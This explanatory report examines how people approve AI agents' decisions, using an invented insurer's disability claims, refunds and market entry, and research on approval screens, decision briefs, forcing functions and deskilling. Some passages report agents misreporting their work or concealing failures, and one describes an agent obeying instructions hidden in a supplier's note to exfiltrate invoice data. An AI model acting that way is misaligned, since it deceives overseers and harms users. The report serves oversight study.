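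A plan is short and easy to discuss. If the agent handling the bus driver's claim proposes to collect the medical reports, compare them with the policy and draft a decision, the handler can object that the plan leaves no time for the surgeon to reply. But she can't tell from the plan that the agent will later mistake the date of a report for the date of the examination. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents for everyday tasks, warns that a plausible plan can mislead people into trusting it, and that an agent may take several automated actions to reach a single goal in the plan. Experienced people make this mistake too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

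Approving single actions has the opposite weakness, because the approver sees the detail without the history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into a file. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

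Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
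| Details, the user's instructions and a full history in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence linking the history to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, so the difference between their results measures the benefit of arranging them well. Hossain and colleagues estimate that better arrangement reduced approvals of forbidden actions by about 8 percentage points, but with only 20 people per screen, the 95% interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. With each screen, reviewers made 7 wrong approvals out of 30 when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. The insurer shouldn't assume its own reviewers would match the study's detection rates, because someone who sees a forbidden request every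 other time has far more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one once a month.

A finished result gives the approver something concrete to examine, but it can look right when it isn't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. A result also doesn't show what the agent did to produce it. The refusal letter to the bus driver looks the same whether the agent waited for the surgeon's report or closed the request for it.

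For disability refusals, the insurer should therefore ask for approval of the finished recommendation, together with the history, just before the letter goes out. For market entry, the directors should approve the list of countries and the main assumptions before the AI builds an analysis on them, and then vote on the result. For refunds, approving the rule is enough.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how some companies combine several forms of approval. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand control back to a person, who can change the details of an action before it goes ahead. Being able to change the action would suit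 the bus driver's claim, since the best response may be to order a new examination, which a screen with only "approve" and "reject" doesn't offer.

### The decision brief

The decision brief is the short document or screen that the approver uses to decide. The four principles behind Hossain and colleagues' best screen also apply to the brief. It should repeat the user's original instructions word for word, show the exact action the software will carry out, state the combined effect of that action and the steps before it, and link every claim to evidence, marking any gaps. At the upper stakes levels, the approver also needs to see the alternatives the AI rejected and how to reverse the decision.

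A brief for the bus driver's claim might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Effect of approving | The driver receives a formal refusal today. He gets no benefit, which would have been €1,400 a month. |
| Policy wording | "We pay a monthly benefit while you are unable to work." The policy does not define "unable to work". |
| Evidence for refusing | Examining doctor, 3 March, page 2: "He can sit for four hours at a time." The doctor saw him once. |
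| Evidence against refusing | Surgeon, 28 May, page 1: "I operated again on 12 May. He cannot yet sit through a shift." |
| Choices behind the recommendation | The AI took "unable to work" to mean unable to do any job. If it means unable to drive a bus, the evidence favours paying. |
| Rejected alternatives | Pay the claim. Order a new examination, which would take three weeks. |
| What nobody knows | How long he can sit since the second operation. Whether the first doctor considered driving. |
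| How to undo it | Reopen the claim and pay the missing months with interest. This happens only if he appeals or somebody notices the error. |

The handler can read this brief in less than a minute and spend the rest of her time on the file. Anyone who reads it will hesitate to approve the refusal, and should. She can see what to ask for from the row about what nobody knows. The brief has no confidence label because a label such as "high" applies to the whole recommendation and doesn't show her which document to open.

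An engineer approving a level 2 software change needs only the first and last rows. The brief for the market entry would need an extra row for each important assumption, such as the 6% growth rate, showing what would happen if that assumption is false.

The brief quotes the doctor and the surgeon directly because many people don't follow links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with AI answers that were sometimes wrong. When links to sources were available, 189 of the 308 never clicked one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also notes that few people inspect the evidence behind an AI's answer, even though links can reduce over-reliance. A handler who sees the two quotations one above the other can notice, without opening anything, that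 the second operation came after the examination.

### Summaries written by the system under review

The AI that recommended the refusal is poorly suited to write the row of evidence against it. If it had understood what the second operation meant, it would probably have recommended something else. Its summary will tend to leave out whatever it overlooked, and the handler will see no sign that a fact is missing.

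An agent's account of its own actions can also be false. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company work with an agent that operates a web browser. One participant was ordering a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. In another task, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, although participants could edit the plan, watch the browser and take over at any time.

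Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents gave misleading reasons for their actions or concealed failures in their reports. They suggest that training an agent on people's approvals could make the problem worse, because every tired approver who accepts a smooth summary rewards the agent for writing more of them. This could happen without anyone intending it, though they have not measured the effect. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit summaries too, by presenting an approver with a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

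*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an agent's work verifiable only if people can check its success, side effects and compliance with policy using evidence "outside the model's own narrative". Hossain and colleagues built software that supplies such evidence. It records the commands the agent actually issues and tracks which files the agent used to make others. If the agent reads the raw invoices before writing a report, the software lists them among the report's sources, whether or not the agent copied anything from them. When the record is incomplete, the software reports the result as unknown and doesn't count the action as safe.

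In a separate test without human reviewers, this software detected 89% of 120 forbidden actions. When it could also block actions, the share of forbidden effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%. But such software gives no warning about the violations it misses, and an approver who relies on it may take the lack of a warning as a sign of safety.

The insurer can fill in much of the brief without asking the AI. Its software can copy the policy wording, list every medical document by date, show which ones the AI opened, and use the command waiting to run to show what approval will do. A second AI, which has not seen the first one's summary, can search the file for the best case against the recommendation. It may miss the same things as the first, so the brief should mark the rows that an AI wrote. A command log will not show that the AI chose a strict reading of "unable to work",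 so the handler will see that choice only if it is on a list of known problems or the second AI questions it.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Many AI systems justify their recommendations in a few paragraphs of text. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, this made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The percentages show how often participants agreed with the AI:

| What accompanied the answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
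|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen misleading questions. Sources were the only addition that clearly raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of their benefit when the AI was wrong. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent.

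In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of accepting it. In their account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier. If reading the explanation is as much work as doing the task, people skip it and accept the answer.

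In a study using mazes, 731 people had to say which of four exits was the right one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was correct 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. The drawn path made no difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. In the largest mazes, finding the way was hard but spotting a crossed wall was fairly easy, and people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. A path described in words ("left, up, right") was harder to check, and people who received one accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation.

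In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent also reduced over-reliance, so over-reliance depends on the reward for being right as well as the effort of checking.

The two dated quotations in the decision brief are meant to work like the path drawn on the maze. Three paragraphs about the driver's capacity for sedentary work would be more like the path described in words. The comparison is limited because anyone can recognise a wall in a maze, but two competent handlers may disagree about whether a surgeon's letter outweighs an examination. The brief also cannot mark wrong refusals in blue, because software that could identify them that reliably could stop them itself.

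Tests with AI agents have been less encouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways to summarise an agent's work, again with 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. The researchers then built a display that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it than with the ordinary display, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

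The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy. But the rise in confidence suggests that a clear brief can reassure people as well as inform them. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The insurer's brief should therefore describe what the AI found and couldn't find, instead of how carefully it worked.

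### Making people think before they approve

People may only glance at a brief, even a well-designed one. Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Medicine has used them for years, for example by requiring a doctor to rule out an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient that was highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. One group recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. A third saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

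When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion and explanation followed it 64% of the time, compared with an average of 48% across the three forcing methods. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with the forcing methods, but people who had no AI found it 49% of the time. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives the insurer no reason to prefer one of them.

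Forcing also didn't improve the results overall. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. The insurer could still accept some unnecessary doubt in return for catching more errors, because a wrong refusal is far worse than sending a correct one for a second medical opinion. Participants tended to dislike the designs in which they best resisted the AI's mistakes. People who enjoy demanding mental work also gained more from forcing on average, so the reviewers who most need it may benefit least.

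Each method needs some adaptation for disability claims. A 30-second delay on each of 30 refusals would add only 15 minutes a day, but a handler can open three files at once and answer her email while the delays run. Showing the AI's recommendation only on request has little effect if she always requests it. Requiring her to record her own judgement before seeing the recommendation is harder to evade, and it leaves a record of how often she and the AI disagree.

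But the handler's queue contains only refusals, so she knows the AI's recommendation before she opens the file. To get her own judgement, the insurer would have to mix in claims that the AI recommends paying. The brief could then show her the policy wording and the medical evidence first, and the recommendation only after she has written "pay", "refuse" or "find out more", with a reason. She could avoid committing herself by always writing "find out more", so she should also have to name what is missing.

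Another method is to ask the reviewer questions about the AI's reasoning before accepting a verdict. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, choosing from options that included a false one. A second had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

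People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the "what if" questions, but they did not do significantly better than people who answered no questions. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences among participants and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of a correct verdict were less than half those of the group without questions. The raw figures, however, put the assumptions group first, so the experiment doesn't settle whether such questions help. Participants rated the combination of both kinds of question as the most helpful, although it didn't measurably improve their verdicts. An insurer that judged its screens by a staff survey could therefore choose the wrong ones.

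Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, recommend using many such methods together. Their position paper bases its argument on earlier research and doesn't test the proposals on approvers. They hold that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires, so developers should give the person's needs as much weight as the agent's capabilities.

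Besides having approvers record their own view first, they propose short questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change the approver's mind or what assumption the approval rests on. They would have agents finish a logical unit of work and present it as one batch, so that people can judge related actions together. Automated checks would handle anything that requires no judgement. For employers, they propose breaks, rotation between tasks, seeded errors, and practice without AI to limit the loss of skill. They also want to separate roles so that nobody gives an approval they benefit from.

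They expect the objection that better explanations and logs would be enough. They reply that people rarely study explanations in detail, and that no screen can make up for exhaustion or for a reviewer who doesn't know the field. This argument is persuasive but limited, and the evidence on written explanations supports it. No one knows whether using all the measures works better than using two or three, and each one takes time from the same 45 minutes.

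### Checking that the approver understood

Forcing functions encourage people to think, but finding out whether they understood requires asking them. In the experiment on approval screens by Hossain and colleagues, comprehension rose from 57% to 82% across the four screens while approvals of forbidden actions fell from 55% to 24%. This fits the idea that understanding helps people catch errors but doesn't prove it, because the better screens could have improved comprehension and error detection separately. The case for using the following checks on AI approvals rests on such indirect evidence and on reasoning about how approvers behave.

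**Teach-back** is a method from medicine in which a clinician explains a treatment, then asks the patient to say in their own words what they will do and why. If the answer is wrong, the clinician assumes the explanation was at fault and explains again. At the insurer, a colleague could ask the handler what will happen to the bus driver and how the refusal could be wrong. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments suggest that trying to explain may also show her what she doesn't know. But success in clinics wouldn't guarantee success here, because the handler needs to find mistakes in the refusal rather than remember instructions.

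Five minutes of teach-back takes ten minutes of working time because it occupies two people. Doing it for 30 refusals a day would take five hours, and the insurer's five claims handlers have only two and a half hours to spare. Teach-back therefore suits a new handler's first weeks, a few random refusals, and every level 4 decision. Questioning each of ten directors about the market entry for 15 minutes would also take five hours of working time, but only once and with €40 million at stake.

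People can pass a teach-back by rephrasing the summary, much as most of the analysts who worked with agents repeated the agents' arguments. The questioner should ask about something the summary doesn't cover. She might ask a director which country he would choose if the proposed one were unavailable, and why.

**Three case-specific questions** are cheaper, because the handler can answer them on the screen before the "approve" button becomes active. For the bus driver they might be:

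- Which document is the strongest evidence against refusing, and what is its date?
- What would you have to learn to change your decision?
- How would the insurer find out if this refusal were wrong?

At three minutes per refusal, the questions would take an hour and a half a day, which fits into the handlers' spare time. The closest evidence for the questions is the mixed results of Ghosh and colleagues, so the insurer should first try them on half of its refusals and compare the two halves. Handlers will be tempted to paste in answers from an earlier file or to ask an AI. The brief also reveals the answer to the first question, so the insurer can ask that question before showing the row of evidence against refusing. It can also replace one of the other questions with one about a detail that appears only in the file. A colleague then has to read some of the answers, because handlers who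 learn that nobody reads them will soon type anything. This check suits level 3, where the approver has to know the evidence and the likely errors.

**Quizzes before merging** apply the same idea to software. Merging means adding a change to the shared program, and a company can set its tools to block a merge until an engineer answers a few questions about the change. A five-minute quiz on each of the insurer's 40 daily changes would take three hours and 20 minutes. Its four engineers have no spare time, so they would have to shorten their reviews to take the quizzes. For ordinary level 2 changes, the insurer should skip the quiz and ask only how to restore the old version, because the 500-customer limit already contains the damage. A change that permanently deletes customer records is at level 3 and should require the full quiz.

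The easiest way to produce the questions is to have the AI write them, as Ghosh and colleagues did for their questions about assumptions. But an AI that wrote the change will ask only about the effects it knows of. If it overlooked that the disability payments use the same code, it won't ask about them. An engineer can also guess among multiple-choice answers or get the answer from another AI. An open question such as "What else uses this code?" is harder to guess, and she has to look beyond the change to answer it. Using an AI to search the code still serves the quiz's purpose if she checks what it finds.

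**An independent second approver** may catch errors the first one missed, but doesn't measure how well the first one understood the decision. If each of two handlers independently caught 13.6% of wrong refusals, together they would catch about 25%. On the insurer's invented figures, a second 45-minute review would pay for itself if it caught 3.5% of the errors that remained after the first. The second reviews would take 22.5 more hours a day, so the insurer would have to hire five more handlers.

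This calculation assumes that the two approvers judge independently, which they may not. Two handlers who trained together and read the same brief may both accept that "unable to work" means unable to do any job. The second may also sign because the first has signed, while the first takes less care because someone else will look. Two colleagues with long queues can approve each other's files without reading them. The insurer can reduce these problems by assigning the second approver at random, hiding the first verdict from her, and giving her the file before the brief. It should always use a second approver at level 4. At level 3, it can begin with refusals where the first handler disagreed with the AI at first and then changed her mind. If those second reviews find enough errors, it can hire more people.

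### Whether the tests cause paralysis

A manager could object that these checks replace one bottleneck with another. The insurer's approvers already had too many approvals to give each one enough attention, and now the insurer also wants them to write answers, take quizzes and question each other. Buçinca and colleagues found that people tend to dislike the designs that protect them from the AI's errors, and annoyed employees look for ways around a check.

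The objection holds for any check that applies to every decision. Three minutes of questions for each of the insurer's 2,070 daily refunds, software changes and refusals would take more than 100 hours a day, over twice the time its nine reviewers have for all their work. Asking the same questions only for the 30 refusals would take an hour and a half. Reserving tests for levels 3 and 4 saves nearly all of the time, because the great majority of decisions are at the lower levels.

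The five people who handle disability claims will still find the questions annoying, because together they will face them 30 times a day. The insurer can let them replace a question that has become routine, and it has to count the time the questions take as part of their work.

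## What to do when nobody available understands enough

Before the vote on the market entry, a colleague who did not work on the proposal asks the insurer's directors where the assumed 6% growth comes from. None of them knows, and neither do the strategy staff. If the directors vote anyway, they are rubber-stamping. If they postpone the vote until everybody understands everything, the result is paralysis. The insurer has other options, roughly in this order of preference:

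1. Make the decision smaller or easier to reverse, so that it requires less understanding.
2. Find someone who understands it.
3. Divide it among people who each understand a part, and make one person responsible for how the parts fit together.
4. Rely on independent evidence that the recommendation is right.
5. Refuse to approve it.

Shrinking the decision comes first because it limits the damage even if the experts are wrong too. Refusal comes last because it gives up whatever the decision was meant to achieve, but if nothing else works, the directors should refuse. Refusing can also do harm. If a handler won't approve the denial of the bus driver's claim and does nothing more, the driver still gets no money.

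### A trial in place of the full commitment

Staged commitment means approving a small first step and deciding on the rest after seeing its results. Instead of committing €40 million, the board could spend up to €2 million on a one-year trial, selling household policies to at most 1,000 customers in one foreign city. The directors can approve this without knowing whether the market will grow by 6% a year, as long as they know that the insurer can afford to lose €2 million, what the trial will measure and when it will stop.

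| Stop selling if | Reason |
|---|---|
| Spending reaches €2 million or there are 1,000 customers | This limits the loss, whatever its cause |
| Fewer than 400 customers have joined after six months | The AI overestimated demand |
| New official figures put market growth below 4% | The full entry would lose money |
| The competitor that the AI left out cuts its prices by more than 10% | The planned prices would no longer attract customers |

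The board should set these conditions before the trial starts, when nobody has a year's work to defend. The trial should end after a year unless the directors vote to continue, so nobody can prolong it by avoiding a vote.

A €2 million loss scores 3 on financial harm instead of 4. But the insurer has never tried anything comparable, which counts as one bad answer in its rating procedure, and a second would put the trial back at level 4. To keep it at level 3, the insurer needs contracts it can cancel cheaply and monthly figures that would show whether the trial is failing. The board should still approve the stopping conditions at level 4, because they will shape its vote on the other €38 million.

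The insurer must also be able to stop when the trial ends. If it signs a ten-year lease during the trial, it has committed itself to more than the trial. When it rates the second stage, it should add together the amounts from both stages, as with any split project.

Suppose the full entry has a 30% chance of failing and losing the whole €40 million, and the trial would expose half of these failures. The insurer then has a 15% chance of losing €2 million instead of €40 million, which lowers its expected loss by €5.7 million. The board has to weigh this against a year's delay and the chance that the trial stops an entry that would have succeeded.

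The directors cannot learn everything from the trial. A competitor that ignores a trial with 1,000 customers may start a price war once the insurer has 50,000. If 5% of customers make a claim in a year, the insurer should expect 50 claims from 1,000 customers, but the number could easily fall anywhere from 37 to 63 by chance alone. Premiums that cover 50 claims may not cover 60, so the directors will still not know whether the prices are right.

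The insurer cannot test a disability refusal on a small scale, but it can avoid an irreversible loss while it finds out more. It can order a new examination of the bus driver and pay him a provisional benefit for the three weeks this takes, at a cost of about €970 in benefits.

### Dividing the understanding

If the insurer can't make the decision small enough, it should look for someone who understands it. A person who has sold insurance in the new country may be able to explain the growth figure in an hour, and waiting a week for her will usually do less harm than a wrong vote. The directors can rely on her under the conditions company law sets for relying on experts.

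Often nobody understands the whole of a decision. At an insurer, an actuary understands the prices, a lawyer the licence and an engineer the claims system. Suppose the actuary assumes that customers will stay for five years, the time the insurer needs to recover the cost of winning them. The lawyer knows that customers can cancel every month. Each report is correct on its own, but the insurer will lose money on everyone who leaves early.

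Each specialist should therefore write down what he has assumed about the others' work. The person responsible for how the parts fit together then takes each assumption to the specialist who can confirm or reject it. Five specialists form ten pairs, and any pair's assumptions may conflict. She also has to look for assumptions that no specialist is responsible for, such as the 6%, which marketing and finance may both have copied from the AI's summary. She should be able to say which facts from the lawyer would change the actuary's calculation, but she doesn't have to redo it.

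This fails if she only collects the specialists' signatures, because after a loss all five could truthfully say that their own part was correct. She should therefore put her name on the recommendation to the board, and a colleague should test her on how the parts connect before the directors vote.

### Emergencies

One evening, an insurer's AI reports that someone is redirecting customers' payments with stolen passwords. It recommends stopping all payments and deleting the affected accounts. The engineer on duty doesn't know how the attacker got in, and finding out would take until morning. If she does nothing, the attacker will steal more money.

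In an emergency, the approver should choose the step that is easiest to undo, even if another might work better. For example, an engineer can stop payments and restart them later, but she may not be able to restore deleted accounts. To approve the pause, she needs to know only what will stop, who will be affected and how to restart payments, although the stakes would normally require her to understand more. Her approval should expire after two hours. By then, a more senior engineer must either restart payments or extend the pause. Somebody who wasn't involved should review the decision the next day.

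The insurer has to decide in advance who can declare an emergency and on what grounds. Otherwise an impatient manager can avoid review by claiming a decision is urgent, and so can a fraudster who writes "urgent" on an invoice. If engineers declare an emergency every week, the insurer probably has too few reviewers.

### Approving a rule for a class of cases

For refunds, a manager approves a rule instead of each case. The rule might look like this:

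| Part of the rule | What the manager approves |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Customers get small emergency costs back quickly |
| Limits | €100 per event, household policies only, at most 3,000 refunds a day |
| Exceptions | A person decides if someone has been hurt, or if a document contains instructions to the AI |
| Pause | Refunds stop if reviewers find four errors in the weekly sample |
| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if the policy wording or the AI model changes |

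Approving the rule authorizes about 250,000 refunds over six months, so it is a level 3 decision, even though each refund is level 1.

The payment software can enforce the €100 limit, but the AI has to recognise the exceptions. For example, a customer may mention in passing that her son cut his hand on the broken window. Before signing, the manager should know how often the AI missed such remarks in tests and what would happen to a customer whose remark it missed.

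She also needs to know how soon the pause would start if errors increased. Suppose reviewers check 199 refunds a week and notice half of the errors. At the usual error rate of 1%, they will find four or more errors in a week's sample by chance about once a year. If the rate rises to 3%, they will take about three weeks on average to find that many, and the insurer will have lost around €50,000 by then. If she finds that loss too high, she can pay for a larger sample or accept more false alarms.

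The expiry date prompts a real review only if the manager can choose not to renew the rule. If the rule lapses, checking the refunds will take 67 clerk-hours a day, and the insurer doesn't have enough clerks. A manager who begins the renewal on the last day will therefore approve it whatever she finds. She should start a month earlier, with a new sample and a list of everything that has changed.

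In *The red flag for AI?*, Matt Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, accepts that an AI can repeat the same error on a large scale, but thinks advance testing, live monitoring and automatic stops control this risk better than a person approving every decision. He compares such approval to a British law of 1865 that made a man with a red flag walk 60 yards ahead of each self-propelled vehicle. He makes an exception for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual.

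Palmer also quotes an opposing view from the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of data protection authorities, that human oversight is unlikely to be effective if people can get a remedy only after a decision has affected them. This is a strong argument against using rule approval for disability refusals, because the bus driver may miss his rent before anyone corrects the mistake, but a weak one for refunds, where a customer waits a few days for €40.

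### When evidence can replace understanding

An approver who doesn't understand a recommendation may still have good evidence that it is right, such as test results, a track record or the verdict of a second AI. The insurer should accept such evidence in place of comprehension only if

- the evidence is independent of the maker of the AI
- somebody has measured how many known errors the AI or the check lets through, and how many correct decisions the check stops
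- the tested cases resemble the one at hand.

A supplier who chooses the test cases can leave out the difficult ones without lying about the results. The insurer should pick its own, such as 100 old refusals that doctors and claims specialists have found wrong and 100 they have found right. The insurer can't infer how well any system would do on these files from a result on a different task, such as Anthropic's classifier blocking 89% of dangerous commands.

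A track record is weak evidence if it counts only successful appeals as errors, since many wrongly refused claimants never appeal. The record also has to cover similar cases. If the AI has mostly assessed office workers with back injuries, its results are little help in judging its decision about a man who has to drive a bus. A new model starts without a record.

A second AI is a less independent check than it seems, even if another company made it, because it will tend to accept the mistakes that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often share mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even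 when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

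independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five models with two styles of instruction each. The judges had to pick the better of two answers, and their average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, which made them worth only 1.4 judges. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, and does not predict how often the majority will be right.

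The insurer can use the same correlation to estimate what a second check would add. If each of two AI checks misses 10% of wrong refusals and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.56, both miss 0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 6%. The second check still helps, but far less than it would if the errors were independent. Using a different type of AI for the second check may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge.

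Counting votes as independent can also mislead an insurer choosing between two claims systems. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, it made one side look significantly better when a test that allowed for shared errors found no significant difference. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and shared errors. The insurer could use its 200 old files for this.

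Refunds can meet all three conditions. Disability refusals can meet them for common injuries, although the law may still require a person to decide. The market entry can't, because the insurer has no earlier entries to test the AI on.

### Whether verification makes understanding unnecessary

The best argument for relying on verification is that it might protect more people. The insurer refuses about 7,500 disability claims a year, and in this invented example 375 of those refusals are wrong. Suppose a tested automated check stops 80% of the wrong refusals, while handlers who understand each file stop 40%. With the check, 75 people would still be wrongly refused, compared with 225 if the insurer relied on its handlers. It would be hard to justify the extra 150 wrong refusals to the people affected by saying that the insurer valued a handler's understanding. The insurer could use both, but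 adding handlers may do harm if they overturn correct results or use money that could improve the check.

If the bus driver asks why the insurer refused his claim, "our system is right in 98% of similar cases" gives him nothing to dispute. He needs to know that the insurer relied on an examination in March, so that he can reply that he had another operation in May. Somebody then has to understand his reply well enough to change the decision. The insurer could leave this to a handler who studies the file only when a claimant objects, but that wouldn't help claimants who never object.

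Relying on tests also changes who is responsible. A handler who approves a decision because the tests were good can't answer for the reasoning in the driver's case, but the manager who chose to rely on the tests can answer for that choice if she understands what they measured and which cases they left out. Testing reduces the number of people who need to understand the decision, but at least one person still has to understand the tests.

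Testing also doesn't protect against a wrong goal. If the specialists who prepared the 200 test files took "unable to work" to mean unable to do any job, an AI with the same reading will score well while refusing claims from every bus driver who can no longer drive but could work at a desk. More tests of the same kind would make the insurer more confident without revealing the error. Handlers who understand the files may share this reading, just as the analysts nearly always accepted their agents' choice of method. But a handler who has to explain the refusal to a bus driver is at least likely to hear the objection.

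The disagreement depends largely on whether people can say in advance what a correct decision is. For a refund, they mostly can, so the insurer can verify results without anyone understanding each case. For a market entry, the directors also have to decide how much risk to take and what kind of company to run, and they can't settle that with a test. Disability refusals are in between. Automated checks should stop as many factual errors as possible, but a person should still understand the chosen interpretation and be able to defend it to the claimant.

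### Keeping the skill that approval requires

All of these options except refusal need somebody who can judge the work or the tests, and people may lose that ability if an AI does the work for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out growths. The doctors then worked with the AI on some days and without it on others.

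The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, also below the rate before its introduction, but that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

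The AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also warns that differences between the two groups of patients may have affected the result despite the statistical adjustments.

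A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
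|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. Some of the inexperienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is removed. That would do little to reassure the insurer, whose handlers would use the AI every day and need to notice its mistakes while using it.

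People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial for Anthropic in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the library with the assistant available averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Developers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

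The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is what an approver has to do. But how people used the assistant seemed to matter. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code, then asked it questions until they understood, and they averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after the task, so the trial doesn't show what anyone would have remembered a month later.

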